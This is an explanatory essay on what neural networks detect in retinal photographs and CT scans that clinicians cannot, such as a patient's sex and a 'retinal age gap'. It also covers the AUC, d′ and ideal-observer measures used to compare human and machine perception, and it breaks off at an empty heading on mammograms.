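# What machine learning reads in medical images that human experts cannot, and what this shows about superhuman perception

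## Medical images, expert readers and trained networks

A neural network can tell from a photograph of the back of the eye whether the patient is a man or a woman. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, reported a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tested ophthalmologists on the same question and found that they did no better than chance.

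Results like these are often presented as examples of superhuman perception, which means performing better than a particular group of people on a particular task under stated conditions. Judging whether they qualify requires some knowledge of what the images contain and how doctors and networks learn to read them, as well as a way to score both on the same scale.

### What the pictures record

To take a fundus photograph, a camera shines white light through the pupil and records the small part of it that the retina reflects. The colour picture shows the retina face-on and is about 45 degrees wide on most modern machines, according to *Imaging retinal melanin*, a review of imaging methods. In *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision*, Google's own account of the Poplin study, Peng (2018) identifies the landmarks: the macula, which serves sharp central vision, is a dark spot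 in the middle; the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, is a bright spot to one side; and the blood vessels arc out from the disc as dark red lines. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses near-infrared light, which travels further into tissue, to produce cross-sections of the layers beneath the retina's surface with a resolution of micrometres.

X-rays and computed tomography (CT) scans both measure how much of a beam the body absorbs. An ordinary X-ray projects a three-dimensional body onto a flat image, so a rib and the lung behind it overlap. A CT scan produces cross-sections instead, which *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) compares to the slices of a loaf of bread. As the radiologist scrolls through them, a small nodule in the lung suddenly appears and then disappears.

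All of these are grids of numbers. A colour photograph has three numbers at each point, for red, green and blue. A CT scan has one, on the Hounsfield scale, which runs from −1000 for gas through 0 for water to several thousand for metal. CT files usually allow 4,096 values per point, but a standard screen can show only 256 greys, so the radiologist has to choose which part of the scale to view, a step called windowing. For a window with centre L and width W, the software shows everything below L − W/2 as black and everything above L + W/2 as white, and spreads the values in between evenly over the greys. With L = 40 and W = 400, a common choice for soft tissue, every value under −160 is black, including nearly all of the lung. The choice of window can determine what a doctor finds. *A review of visualization techniques of post-mortem computed tomography data* reproduces one scan of a neck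 in four windows, and the material blocking the airway appears in only one.

A network can take in the stored numbers directly, so it needs no window. The size of this advantage depends partly on how many greys a person can tell apart, and estimates vary widely. *Seeing or believing in hyperplexed spatial proteomics via antibodies* (2024) cites one published figure of about 870 and another of about 30. The advantage is real in CT but easy to exaggerate, since a radiologist can step through as many windows as she likes. It explains much less about what networks read in retinal images, because fundus photographs usually come as ordinary colour files with 256 levels per colour, which is roughly what a screen displays anyway.

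### How a doctor learns to read them

Expert readers are first taught to recognise signs of disease. Ophthalmologists, for example, learn that high blood pressure damages the retina in recognisable ways, and that a fragment of cholesterol lodged in a retinal vessel can be a sign of disease in the heart or arteries. Radiologists also learn to search images in a set order. In one commonly taught routine for chest X-rays, they start at the bottom of the right lung, examine that lung and then the left, and then look again to compare the two sides.

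Experienced radiologists mostly abandon the routine. Waite and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 4% of radiologists' eye movements were comparisons between the lungs, and others in which experts picked out subtle abnormalities in images shown for a quarter of a second. Much of the skill therefore comes from seeing cases, and from patterns that the doctor may be unable to put into words. The number of cases is small by a computer's standards. The interns in *Early stage of radiological expertise modulates resting-state local coherence* each reviewed at least 767 during a month in an X-ray department. Radiologists also miss much of what is in the images, so a program that outperforms them may still make many errors. Waite and colleagues put the error rate on films that contain an abnormality at roughly a third, and write that it has not improved in seven decades.

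Feedback greatly speeds up this learning. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, showed hip X-rays to students with no medical background and asked whether each one contained a fracture. Surgeons had confirmed every fracture. After a mistake, the student saw the image again, with arrows marking the break if there was one. Nobody taught them any rules. The average student never reached the level of first- and second-year residents, even after 1,280 images. The best five in each group did much better, and Chen and colleagues estimate that students of that calibre would match board-certified radiologists after about 1,121 images, or 52 minutes. The comparison included only five radiologists and one kind of fracture, so it is weak evidence about radiology as a whole. It does show how quickly a motivated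 novice can learn from corrected examples, and Chen and colleagues note that residents usually get no such immediate correction.

The same paper mentions telling men from women by their faces, a task at which nearly everyone is already an expert. People use many cues, such as the distances between features or the contrast between lips and skin. Each cue is unreliable alone, and most people could not list them. So neither reading sex from an image nor combining weak cues is beyond human ability in general.

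Ophthalmologists lack practice at telling a patient's sex from the retina. They "are not trained to recognize patient sex", as Delavari and colleagues put it, and they have no reason to train themselves, because the patient's sex is in the chart or plain from meeting the patient. Since they never have to guess it from the retina, they get no feedback to learn from. They do see thousands of retinas while knowing each patient's sex, but they are looking for disease, and years of exposure have evidently given them no usable sense of the difference. Chen's students did keep improving during a test that gave no feedback, but by then they were already looking for a difference.

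### How a network learns

A network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns the pixel values of an image into a score, say between 0 for "woman" and 1 for "man". The adjustable numbers in the chain are its weights, and the one that Poplin and colleagues used had 22 million of them. They began with random weights, which give worthless scores. For each training image the computer then compared the network's score with the label, the answer attached to the image, and changed the weights slightly in the direction that shrank the error. In its simplest form the rule for each weight w is

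new w = old w − step size × (rate at which the error grows as w grows).

If a man's photograph scored 0.60, it might score 0.61 after the adjustment. The process repeats for image after image. To keep the network from memorising its examples, Poplin and colleagues ended training when its performance stopped improving on a small set of images not used to adjust the weights. They averaged the scores of ten networks for the final result.

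The label is the network's only guidance. Nobody tells it which features to use or gives it a definition of a vessel or an optic disc. It can therefore learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the error, including one that no doctor has described. For the same reason, researchers can't simply read off what the pattern is or assume that it has anything to do with anatomy.

The network's training examples differ from a doctor's in number as well as in kind. Poplin and colleagues trained their network on about 1.78 million photographs from 284,335 patients. At 767 a month, an intern would need more than 190 years to view that many. Every example the network used to learn to predict sex was labelled with the correct answer.

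### Putting people and networks on one scale

The 0.97 at the start of this section is an AUC, short for "area under the curve". A small example shows how it works. Suppose a network scores ten photographs for maleness:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five men (positive cases) | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Five women (negative cases) | 0.65, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 |

There are 25 ways to pair one man with one woman. The first three men outscore all five women, which makes 15 pairs in the right order. The man at 0.60 outscores four women and the man at 0.30 outscores two, which brings the total to 21. The AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so here it is 21/25, or 0.84.

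AUC does not depend on the cut-off between "man" and "woman". A cut-off of 0.55 classifies eight of the ten photographs correctly and a cut-off of 0.25 classifies seven, but the AUC is 0.84 in both cases. AUC also does not depend on how common the positive cases are. About 10% of the UK Biobank volunteers in the Poplin test set smoked, so a program that called everyone a non-smoker would be right about 90% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5.

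To draw the "curve" in the name, one slides the cut-off from the top of the scale to the bottom and, at each position, plots the share of positives above it (the hit rate, β) against the share of negatives above it (the false-alarm rate, α). In the example, each woman adds a strip 0.2 wide under the curve. The strips are 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0 high, so the area is again 0.84.

Psychologists have long tested people in a way that leads to the same number. In a two-alternative forced choice the observer sees one image from each class, here one man's retina and one woman's, and must say which is which. Guessing gives 50%. Suppose the observer forms some impression of maleness from each image and picks the stronger. If the woman's image produces an impression of strength r, the observer is right whenever the man's exceeds r, and the probability of that is the hit rate at a cut-off of r, or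 β(r). Averaging over all women, whose impressions have the distribution p₀, gives

proportion correct = ∫ p₀(r) β(r) dr = ∫ β dα = AUC.

*A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* sets out this derivation. A person who gets 84% of forced choices right therefore discriminates as well as a network with an AUC of 0.84, provided the person does not tend to favour the picture on one side.

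The last measure is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two classes as the observer sees them, in units of the observer's noise. If the impressions for men and women follow two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same standard deviation σ, then d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ. In a forced choice the observer in effect subtracts one impression from the other. The difference has a mean of μ₁ − μ₀ and, because it carries the noise of both, a standard deviation of √2·σ. The chance that it comes out positive is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Writing z for the inverse of Φ and turning the equation round gives

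d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

For a human reader, σ includes inconsistency in scoring the same image. A network gives the same image the same score every time, so its σ reflects only how much scores vary among men's images and among women's. If the two bell curves differ in width, the formula still gives a usable number, with σ² as the average of the two variances.

For tests that show one image at a time, d′ equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). Chen and colleagues value this measure because it removes the effect of any general tendency to favour one answer. The table shows how the measures correspond when the bell-curve assumption holds and the classes are equally common.

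| AUC, or proportion correct in forced choice | d′ | Best accuracy on single images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 57% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 64% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 72% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 82% |
| 0.97 | 2.66 | 91% |

The last column matters because people often mistake an AUC for accuracy on single images. Peng writes that the Google network could distinguish a smoker's retina from a non-smoker's "71% of the time". That figure comes from an AUC of 0.71, which means the network would pick out the smoker in 71% of pairs made up of one smoker and one non-smoker. Given one retina at a time, from equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers, it would be right about 65% of the time.

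### Testing somewhere else

A network's score on images it trained on means little, so researchers hold some images back for testing. They also keep all of a patient's images together in either the training set or the test set, because a network trained on someone's left eye has an unfair advantage when tested on the right.

Even when the training and test sets share no patients, images from one source share cameras, staff, procedures and a type of patient, and a network can come to rely on any of these. External validation means testing on images from a place or population that the network was not trained on. Poplin and colleagues describe their two test sets as independent, and no patient in them appeared in training. But neither set was external in the strict sense, because both came from organisations that had also supplied the training images. One set was a fifth of the UK Biobank volunteers,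 and the other came from EyePACS, an American screening service.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. Their network, also trained on UK Biobank photographs, correctly classified 86.5% of held-back Biobank images and 78.6% of 252 images from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Their reported hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 2.2 for the Biobank images and about 1.6 for the Moorfields images. The Moorfields patients were older on average and came through a specialist hospital, and 43% of their photographs showed disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula. Their photographs were also taken with a different camera, though it was from the same manufacturer.

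Disease looks like the main reason for the drop. Accuracy was 69.4% in eyes with foveal disease and 85.4% in eyes without it. The latter is close to the Biobank figure, which suggests that changing the camera had little effect, but it is based on 144 photographs and has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Both sets of patients were also British, and because the records were anonymous, Korot and colleagues could not rule out that some people were in both.

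## Sex and age read from photographs of the retina

The network that could tell men's retinas from women's came from research on heart disease. Doctors estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke with calculators that use information such as age, sex, blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but some of it is often missing. In one registry of heart patients that Poplin and colleagues cite, fewer than 30% had all the data for a ten-year risk score. A retinal photograph is quick and cheap and needs no blood sample, so Poplin and colleagues tested how much of this information, including sex, a network could recover from one.

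The researchers trained a model on photographs of 48,101 UK Biobank volunteers and 236,234 EyePACS patients, then tested it on 12,026 other volunteers and 999 other patients. The volunteers were mostly white and mostly free of diabetes, and all were photographed with the same model of camera. Most of the EyePACS patients were Hispanic and diabetic, and their clinics used several makes of camera. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.97 in both groups. The test photographs came from the same two sources as the training photographs, so neither test was external, but the agreement makes it hard to attribute the result to one camera or one population.

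### The figures against their baselines

The study's age predictions were off by an average of 3.26 years (the mean absolute error). Many errors were larger, so the usual description of the study as predicting age "within 3.26 years" is misleading. If the errors follow a bell curve, the prediction is off by more than four years for about one person in three, and by more than eight for about one in twenty.

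The average error also needs to be compared with the error from simply guessing. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so a program that answered "57" every time would be off by only about seven years on average. The table compares the network with a program that always guesses the group's average. R² is the share of the variation between patients that the predictions account for. It is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions.

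| Prediction | Network's average miss | Average miss when guessing the mean | Reduction | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, UK Biobank (years) | 3.26 | 7.06 | 54% | 0.74 |
| Age, EyePACS (years) | 3.42 | 8.48 | 60% | 0.82 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 11.35 | 14.57 | 22% | 0.36 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 6.42 | 7.83 | 18% | 0.32 |
| HbA1c (percentage points) | 1.39 | 1.67 | 17% | 0.09 |
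| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 | 9% | 0.13 |

Age is by far the strongest of the numerical predictions. The weakest is arguably HbA1c, a blood test that reflects a patient's average sugar level over the past few months. The network accounted for 9% of the variation in it, yet the abstract lists "HbA1c (within 1.39%)" alongside age and sex as if the results were comparable. Sex and smoking need no separate baseline because their scores are AUCs, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The network scored 0.97 for sex but only 0.71 for smoking, which is less than halfway from guessing to perfect.

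The blood pressure result needs two qualifications. Predicted systolic pressure rose with actual pressure up to about 150 mmHg and then levelled off, so the network was least informative about the patients whose pressure is most dangerous. And the average is a lenient baseline. Blood pressure rises with age, so a network that could read age and nothing else would beat it too. (The abstract puts the error at 11.23 mmHg, slightly below the figure in the table of results. So does the abstract of the journal version, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, which leaves HbA1c out.)

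Poplin and colleagues trained a network to predict from the photograph alone who would suffer a major cardiac event within five years. This prediction had the most obvious medical use but was the least impressive, with an AUC of 0.70. SCORE, a standard European risk calculator, reached 0.72 on the same people, as did a combination of age, systolic pressure, body mass index, sex and smoking. Age alone reached 0.66. Adding the network's output to those five factors raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.73, and adding it to SCORE did not raise it at all. The photograph seems to have provided roughly the same information as the patient's chart, which could still be useful when the chart is incomplete. These results rest on few events, 105 according to the table of results and 150 according to the text, and the margins of error are about 0.05 either way, so the retina could easily make a modest independent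 contribution too small to show up in them.

### The sex result in other eyes

Korot and colleagues, who were clinicians, built their network without writing code, using a Google service that chooses the network's design automatically. The network predicted sex from UK Biobank photographs with an AUC of 0.93, and a second training run gave the same figure. Its AUC for smoking was 0.64, below the 0.71 of the original study. It failed to predict age, possibly because the service could only sort people into age bands.

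The network's accuracies of 86.5% in UK Biobank and 78.6% at Moorfields are both somewhat inflated because they exclude photographs that retina specialists judged too poor to grade, about a third of each test set. The network was right on 77.0% of the 714 rejected Biobank photographs, so its accuracy on the full Biobank set would have been about 83%.

A network that gets three in four right on photographs specialists have rejected is still striking. Korot and colleagues suggest that it responds to variations in brightness too subtle for people to see. They may be right, but specialists can reject a photograph for minor flaws. These specialists rejected any picture in which they could not rule out microaneurysms, the dot-sized bulges that diabetes causes in the smallest vessels. Such a picture may still show the optic disc and the main vessels quite well.

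Korot's patients were all in Britain. Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, trained new networks on 172,170 photographs of 9,956 Malay, Chinese and Indian adults in Singapore. The AUC was 0.87 for a single photograph and 0.94 for a person, with about ten photographs per examination. If the errors on a person's photographs were independent, averaging ten of them would roughly triple d′, but it rose only from about 1.6 to 2.2. Many errors must therefore recur across photographs of the same person, so the networks repeatedly score some men's retinas as female.

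Performance varied with the part of the retina photographed and with the patient's age. For people under 65, the AUC was 0.91 for photographs centred on the optic disc, 0.89 for those centred on the macula and 0.85 for those of the periphery. For older people, the figures were 0.86, 0.83 and 0.76. On 649 peripheral photographs that showed none of the disc, the AUC dropped to 0.69, which is weak but clearly better than guessing. Ethnic group mattered less, with disc-centred photographs giving an AUC of 0.91 for Malay and Chinese participants and 0.88 for Indian participants.

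Betzler and colleagues shrank each photograph from 3504 × 2336 pixels to 300 × 300, which leaves about 1% of the pixels. The networks therefore used information that remains after nearly all the fine detail is lost. An ophthalmologist looking at the original has a far sharper picture than the networks had, so sharper vision can't explain their success.

The lowest figures come from Switzerland. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, took 135,667 fundus images from the eye department of Bern's university hospital and excluded almost nothing. They kept images of every disease the department sees, blurred images, black-and-white images taken in red-free light, and images of different parts of the retina. The AUC for sex was 0.80, with 73% accuracy. OCT did better, with an AUC of 0.84 for a single cross-section and 0.90 for a full volume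 of 49 cross-sections. The AUC rose to 0.95 in volumes without signs of disease.

The Bern networks' score of 0.80 doesn't reflect a failure outside their training population, because they were trained and tested on patients from the same hospital. The Singapore networks were also tested on the population they were trained on. Of the three replications, only Korot's included a test on outsiders. The Bern result shows that mixed clinical images are harder even for a network trained on many of them. Munk and colleagues attribute the gap between their 0.80 and the original study's 0.97 to the original's more uniform patients and photographs, which always showed the disc, the macula and the main vessels. The original network also had about seventeen times as many training photographs.

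This helps to explain the poor result in diseased eyes at Moorfields. Korot's network had learned from generally healthy volunteers, so it may have done badly simply because disease was unfamiliar. The Bern networks had trained on diseased eyes, but they still did worse on some of them. In OCT cross-sections the AUC was 0.88 for healthy scans, 0.87 for those with fluid in the retina, and 0.73 for those with drusen (deposits under the retina) or a related kind of detachment. So some diseases probably destroy or hide part of what distinguishes men's eyes from women's. Age may explain some of the difference, however, because drusen mainly affect older people, and the networks in both Bern and Singapore did worse on older people anyway.

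The replications leave little doubt that fundus photographs carry information about sex. Separate teams found it with different images and network designs, in populations on three continents. The replications give much less support to 0.97 as a general measure of how well networks perform. That result came from testing a network on standard photographs, mostly of eyes without severe damage, from the same two sources as its training data.

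### The retinal age gap

A patient's age is usually already known, so interest in age prediction has shifted to its errors. Researchers call predicted age minus true age the retinal age gap, and they read a positive gap as a sign that the retina, and perhaps the rest of the body, has aged faster than normal. They usually train a network on retinal photographs of healthy people and then apply it to everyone else. This method assumes that true age and biological age are the same in people who are ageing normally, as *Association between gamma-glutamyl transferase levels and the retinal age gap* states.

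A miss can of course also be a plain mistake. In symbols,

gap = (biological age − true age) + the network's error,

and researchers observe only the sum. Training complicates matters further. The label is the true age, so training pushes the whole gap towards zero, including whatever part of it is biological. A network that achieved its training goal perfectly would give everyone a gap of zero and tell a doctor nothing. A lower average error is therefore no guarantee of a better measure of ageing.

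Some of the error has a predictable form. A network that is unsure of a person's age does best, on average, by hedging towards the middle of the range. For a network that minimises its squared error, the average prediction for people of a given age is

average age + R² × (true age − average age).

In the original study's Biobank data, the average age was 57 and the R² was 0.74. With those figures, a typical 67-year-old would get a prediction of 64.4 and a typical 47-year-old would get 49.6. The older group's retinas would look young for their age and the younger group's would look old, purely because of regression to the mean. Researchers can remove this trend by adjusting the gap between predicted and true age for each person's true age, but the random error remains.

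The largest of the recent studies shows how much of the gap between predicted and actual age may be the model's error. In *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026) started with RETFound, a large network already trained on unlabelled retinal images, and trained it to predict age from photographs of 71,343 UK Biobank participants. Its average error was 2.85 years. On participants in the Rotterdam Study, who were not in its training data, the average error was 3.35 years, and its predictions were on average almost two years too low. Trofimova and colleagues treat this underestimate as a bias of the model, although people in Rotterdam may age a little more slowly than the British. They had trained five versions of the network on different portions of the British data. The five versions' predictions for the same Rotterdam photograph typically varied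 by about a year (one standard deviation), and none of that variation can come from the patient.

The framing of the photograph also affects the predicted age. *Macula- Versus Disc-Centered Fundus Photography* compares 12,230 pairs of photographs taken on the same day at Moorfields, one centred on the macula and the other on the disc. The patient's age is the same in both, so any difference between the two predicted ages is error. The average error was 7.09 years for macula-centred photographs and 7.77 for disc-centred ones. Agreement between the two predictions was 0.83 on a scale where 1 means identical. Agreement on the gap between predicted and true age is probably lower, because the shared true age accounts for some of the agreement on predicted age.

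A gap between estimated and actual age may not reflect ageing, even if it is stable and comes from the patient. The RETFound network estimated men's retinas to be 0.28 years younger than women's on average, although women live longer. Taller people tend to have larger eyes, and the difference shrank to 0.16 years when Trofimova and colleagues adjusted for height, so part of it may reflect eye size rather than slower ageing. A history of cataract was also associated with a larger gap. Cataract clouds the lens in front of the retina, which changes the photograph, so some of the "retinal" age may come from the lens.

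Decent evidence suggests that biology accounts for some of the gap. In the same study, people with larger gaps smoked more, had higher blood sugar and, over the following years, were more likely to die or to develop dementia, stroke or heart disease. The associations with death and disease held after adjustment for common cardiovascular risk factors, and pure noise would not produce them. All the associations were small, though. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap, a little under four years, went with a 3% to 20% higher rate of death or disease, depending on the outcome. The link to measurements such as blood sugar never exceeded a tenth of a standard deviation. The gap is therefore useful for studying ageing in tens of thousands of people, but it gives an individual patient very little information.

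Newer work also predicts age from OCT volumes. In Bern, the average error was 6.3 years for fundus images and 4.5 for OCT volumes. The Bern patients ranged far more widely in age than those in UK Biobank, where the error was 2.85 years, so their ages were harder to guess. If the ages in the Bern fundus set followed a bell curve, guessing the average age every time would have missed by about 17 years. The network would then have removed about 60% of that error, at least as much as the original network did in UK Biobank.

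In *Disentangling and Fusing Neurostructural and Vascular Ageing for Retinal Age Prediction*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one set of networks to predict age from OCT scans of the retina's layers and another to predict it from OCT angiography, which maps the retina's blood vessels. The average error was 4.07 years using the layers, 7.37 using the vessels and 4.02 using both. Guessing would miss by about 12 years in this population, so the vessels carry information about age, but they add almost nothing to what the layers provide. The test covered only 76 people, and Zheng and colleagues note that angiography is more prone to artefacts, so the vessels may predict age better than this result indicates.

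Another way to avoid the problem of what the gap means is to treat the output as a disease score expressed in years. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A Disease-specific Retinal Aging Biomarker*, trained a network on eyes graded for age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in old people, so that its "age" rises with the severity of the disease. When they predicted which eyes would progress to the late stage, using this number instead of true age raised the C-index, a measure similar to the AUC for events that happen over time, from 0.715 to 0.756 in a second group of patients not used in training. They warn against treating one year on this scale as equal to a calendar year. A person's two eyes often get different ages, with a correlation of about 0.72. This would be a flaw in a general measure of ageing, but it makes sense for a disease score because macular degeneration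 can be further along in one eye than in the other.

### Retinal age and Parkinson's disease

A retinal age gap can look more useful than it is, as research on Parkinson's disease illustrates. In *Retinal age gap as a predictive biomarker*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 11,052 UK Biobank participants without disease and calculated the gap for 35,834 others, none of whom had Parkinson's at the start. Over a median of nearly six years, 63 of them developed it. After adjustment for age and other factors, each extra year of gap was associated with a 10% higher risk (95% confidence interval 1% to 20%). The quarter of participants with the largest gaps had 4.86 times the risk of the quarter with the smallest, but the confidence interval for that estimate was 1.59 to 14.8.

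Regression to the mean strongly affected the makeup of the quarters. Participants with the "oldest" retinas had an average true age of 49.8, while those with the "youngest" retinas averaged 63.1. Parkinson's becomes more common with age, so the raw comparison is close to meaningless and the result depends on the statistical adjustment. Hu and colleagues adjusted for age, but when two groups differ by 13 years, few people in one are the same age as people in the other, and the model has to extrapolate for the rest. The result also depended on which other factors they adjusted for. When they adjusted only for age, sex and ethnicity, the increase in risk per year of gap was 6%, and the confidence interval included no effect.

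Hu and colleagues then tested how well retinal age could identify people who would develop Parkinson's disease within five years. The AUC was 0.708, compared with 0.717 for a model that used age, sex and smoking, a difference well within chance. They present the two as comparable and see promise in the retinal measure. But the network had learned to predict age, which is the main risk factor for Parkinson's, and a network that read only age from the retina would be expected to score about this well. They do not report whether adding retinal age to age, sex and smoking improves the prediction, which would be a more telling test. With 63 cases, that test would probably have detected only a large improvement.

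Later work has not settled the matter. In *Artificial intelligence applications in Parkinson's disease via retinal imaging*, Jafarizadeh, Ashayeri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and concluded that networks using retinal images have substantial potential to detect the disease earlier and more accurately than clinical evaluation alone. Only two of the 19 studies clearly tested their networks on an outside group of patients. In another paper covered by the review, Ahn and colleagues (2023) graded the severity of the disease from fundus photographs with an AUC of 0.66. Adding the patient's sex and age from the chart raised the AUC to 0.71, although a network can learn to read both from the retina.

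## What it means that an expert cannot perceive something

Ophthalmologists who guess a patient's sex from an image of the retina are right about half the time, and people usually say they "cannot perceive" it. That phrase can describe at least four different situations. The expert may never have been taught what to look for. She may be unable to learn it even with feedback, because she would have to weigh many features at once, each of which differs only slightly between the groups. The difference may be too faint for the eye to detect, or the screen may not show it. Or her visual system may respond to the difference even though she doesn't report it.

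A chance score is compatible with all four, so telling them apart takes further experiments.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody taught the sign | Train people on labelled images, giving the answer after each one | Scores on new images rise well above chance |
| Too many weak cues to weigh | Continue the training until scores stop rising, then test the cues one at a time | People see each cue alone but level off far below the network |
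| Too faint, or lost on the screen | Show the same data with the difference amplified | Scores jump as soon as the display changes |
| Seen but not reported | Record gaze and pupils, or force a choice | Responses differ between the classes although the reports do not |

Success in a training experiment is easier to interpret than failure. When Chen's students learned to spot hip fractures from corrected examples, they showed that novices could learn the sign. If they had failed, the training might just have been too short. A sign can also be both faint and untaught, so more than one explanation can apply.

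An expert may fail to perceive something in an image because nobody has taught the sign, because the difference is too faint to see, or because it requires weighing many cues at once. These cases have very different implications for claims about superhuman perception. In the first, the network's lead may last only until somebody teaches the sign. In the second, the network has the kind of advantage that a microscope has. Only in the third would it have an advantage in something like judgement.

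### A difference of one grey level

An artificial example shows how little it can take to beat human vision. Suppose someone takes a large collection of CT scans whose pixels can have any whole-number value from 0 to 4,095, and rounds every odd value down to the even number below it. This changes no pixel by more than one level. They then split the scans into two groups at random and raise every pixel in one group by one level, so that group has only odd values and the other has only even ones. A one-line program that checks whether the first pixel is odd will sort the scans perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0.

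No radiologist could match it by looking. If a screen with 256 greys displays the full range, each grey stands for 16 consecutive stored values, such as 0 to 15 or 16 to 31. An even number and the odd number just above it always get the same grey, so the original and the raised scan produce the same picture, and no training could help anyone tell them apart.

A narrower window helps a little. With the soft-tissue window of 400 values, raising every value in the scan by one makes about 64% of the pixels within the window one shade of grey brighter. Overall brightness rises by about a quarter of one percent of the screen's range, and the radiologist would have to notice this in patients whose scans differ from one another by much more.

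Without the rounding step, the only clue would be that one group is one level brighter on average, and the program could not detect that either, because brightness varies much more than that between patients.

By the definition used here, the one-line program has superhuman perception because it outperforms every radiologist on a stated task. Yet it contains no information about lungs and would be useless for anything else, so a large lead over human vision is not in itself evidence of intelligence. The lead would disappear if the software painted odd pixels white and even pixels black, because a child could then sort the scans. This is the amplification experiment in the table, which makes the difference visible without adding anything to the data.

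### The best possible observer

To say how much of an image's information a person uses, one needs to know how much is there. Vision scientists calculate this with an ideal observer, a decision-maker that uses everything in the image. For each image x it computes the likelihood ratio

p(x | class 1) / p(x | class 0),

which is how probable the image would be if it came from one class, divided by how probable it would be if it came from the other. It then compares the ratio with a cut-off. No other rule that uses the same image achieves a higher hit rate for the same false-alarm rate.

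A simple case gives a usable formula. Suppose a patch of n pixels is brighter by δ in one class, and each pixel carries independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. The ideal observer averages the patch. Averaging shrinks the noise to σ/√n, so

d′ ideal = δ√n / σ.

With a difference of one grey level and noise of 25 levels, a single pixel has a d′ of only 0.04, but a patch of 10,000 pixels has a d′ of 4, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.998.

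The standard measure of human performance against this limit is

efficiency = (d′ human / d′ ideal)².

A person who reaches a d′ of 2 on the same patch has an efficiency of 25%. The ratio is squared because the ideal d′ grows with the square root of the number of pixels. An ideal observer that could see only a quarter of the patch would also have a d′ of 2, so the person performs as if she used a quarter of the information perfectly.

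Burgess, Wagner, Jennings and Barlow used this approach in 1981 to study how well people discriminate simple patterns in noisy images. Two years later Burgess and Barlow distinguished two ways of falling short, as Legge (1989) explains. Observers may ignore some of the information and process the rest perfectly, or they may use all of it but add noise of their own. The experimenter separates the two by adding known amounts of noise to the image and measuring how strong the pattern must be for people to reach a fixed level of performance. In a simple version of the model,

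d′² = k × E / (N + Nᵢ),

where E is the energy of the pattern, N is the added noise, Nᵢ is the observer's own noise and k is the share of the information that she samples. Rearranging gives E = d′² (N + Nᵢ) / k. If one plots the required energy against the added noise, the result is a straight line. Its slope reveals k, and extending it back to zero energy reveals Nᵢ.

These two quantities bear on different explanations in the table. Internal noise makes a faint difference invisible. A low k means that the information gets through but the observer does not use it, either for lack of teaching or because there is too much to weigh. Human observers have both shortfalls. Legge, Kersten and Burgess (1987), in *Contrast discrimination in noise*, note that even the best human contrast sensitivity, measured with targets on a plain background, falls far short of the ideal. Some differences in the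 light reaching the eye are therefore never visible to anyone.

The method also works for recognising objects, as long as the experimenter controls everything about the images. In *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise*, Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995) used a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid, each drawn by computer from eight viewpoints as a shaded object, a line drawing or a silhouette. With so few possible images and known noise, they could calculate the ideal observer's score. Nobody can calculate it for judging sex from retinal photographs, because that would require knowing how probable every possible photograph is for men and for women.

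A trained network can partly substitute for the ideal observer. It cannot do better than the ideal observer, so its d′ is a lower limit on the ideal d′, and a person's efficiency on the same images is at most (d′ human / d′ network)². The network that told sex from retinal photographs had a d′ of 2.66. Someone who got 60% of forced choices right on those photographs would have a d′ of 0.36, and so an efficiency of at most 1.8%.

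### Why no system can exceed what the image contains

The limit set by the ideal observer is an instance of a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let T be the trait, X the image and A the answer that a system calculates from the image. Write I for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

I(T; A) = I(T; X) − I(T; X | A) ≤ I(T; X).

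The subtracted term is the information the image still provides about the trait once the answer is known. It is never negative, so the answer cannot carry more information about the trait than the image did. Suppose that seven of every ten patients who produce a certain photograph are men. Unless a system answers at random, it must give all ten the same answer, and the best answer is "man", which is wrong three times in ten. A bigger network or more training data can bring accuracy on that photograph closer to the 70% limit but cannot raise the limit. Information from outside the image can, so a patient's chart may improve a prediction.

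If a network succeeds on new patients, the information it used must have been in the file, whether it came from the patient's body or from the way somebody took the picture. Failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since a different network might do better.

The theorem applies to each step as information passes from the body to the image file, the screen, the doctor's eye and finally the doctor's spoken report. The network works from the file and the doctor from the screen, so any information lost in display is available only to the network. Geisler, a vision scientist, uses ideal observers to calculate how much each stage of the visual system limits the stages after it.

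The signal doctors miss in retinal photographs could be a faint difference in colour or brightness spread over a wide area. It can't be fine detail, because the networks in Singapore succeeded on heavily shrunken copies. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which preserves broad differences while reducing noise.

### Fine detail in mammograms

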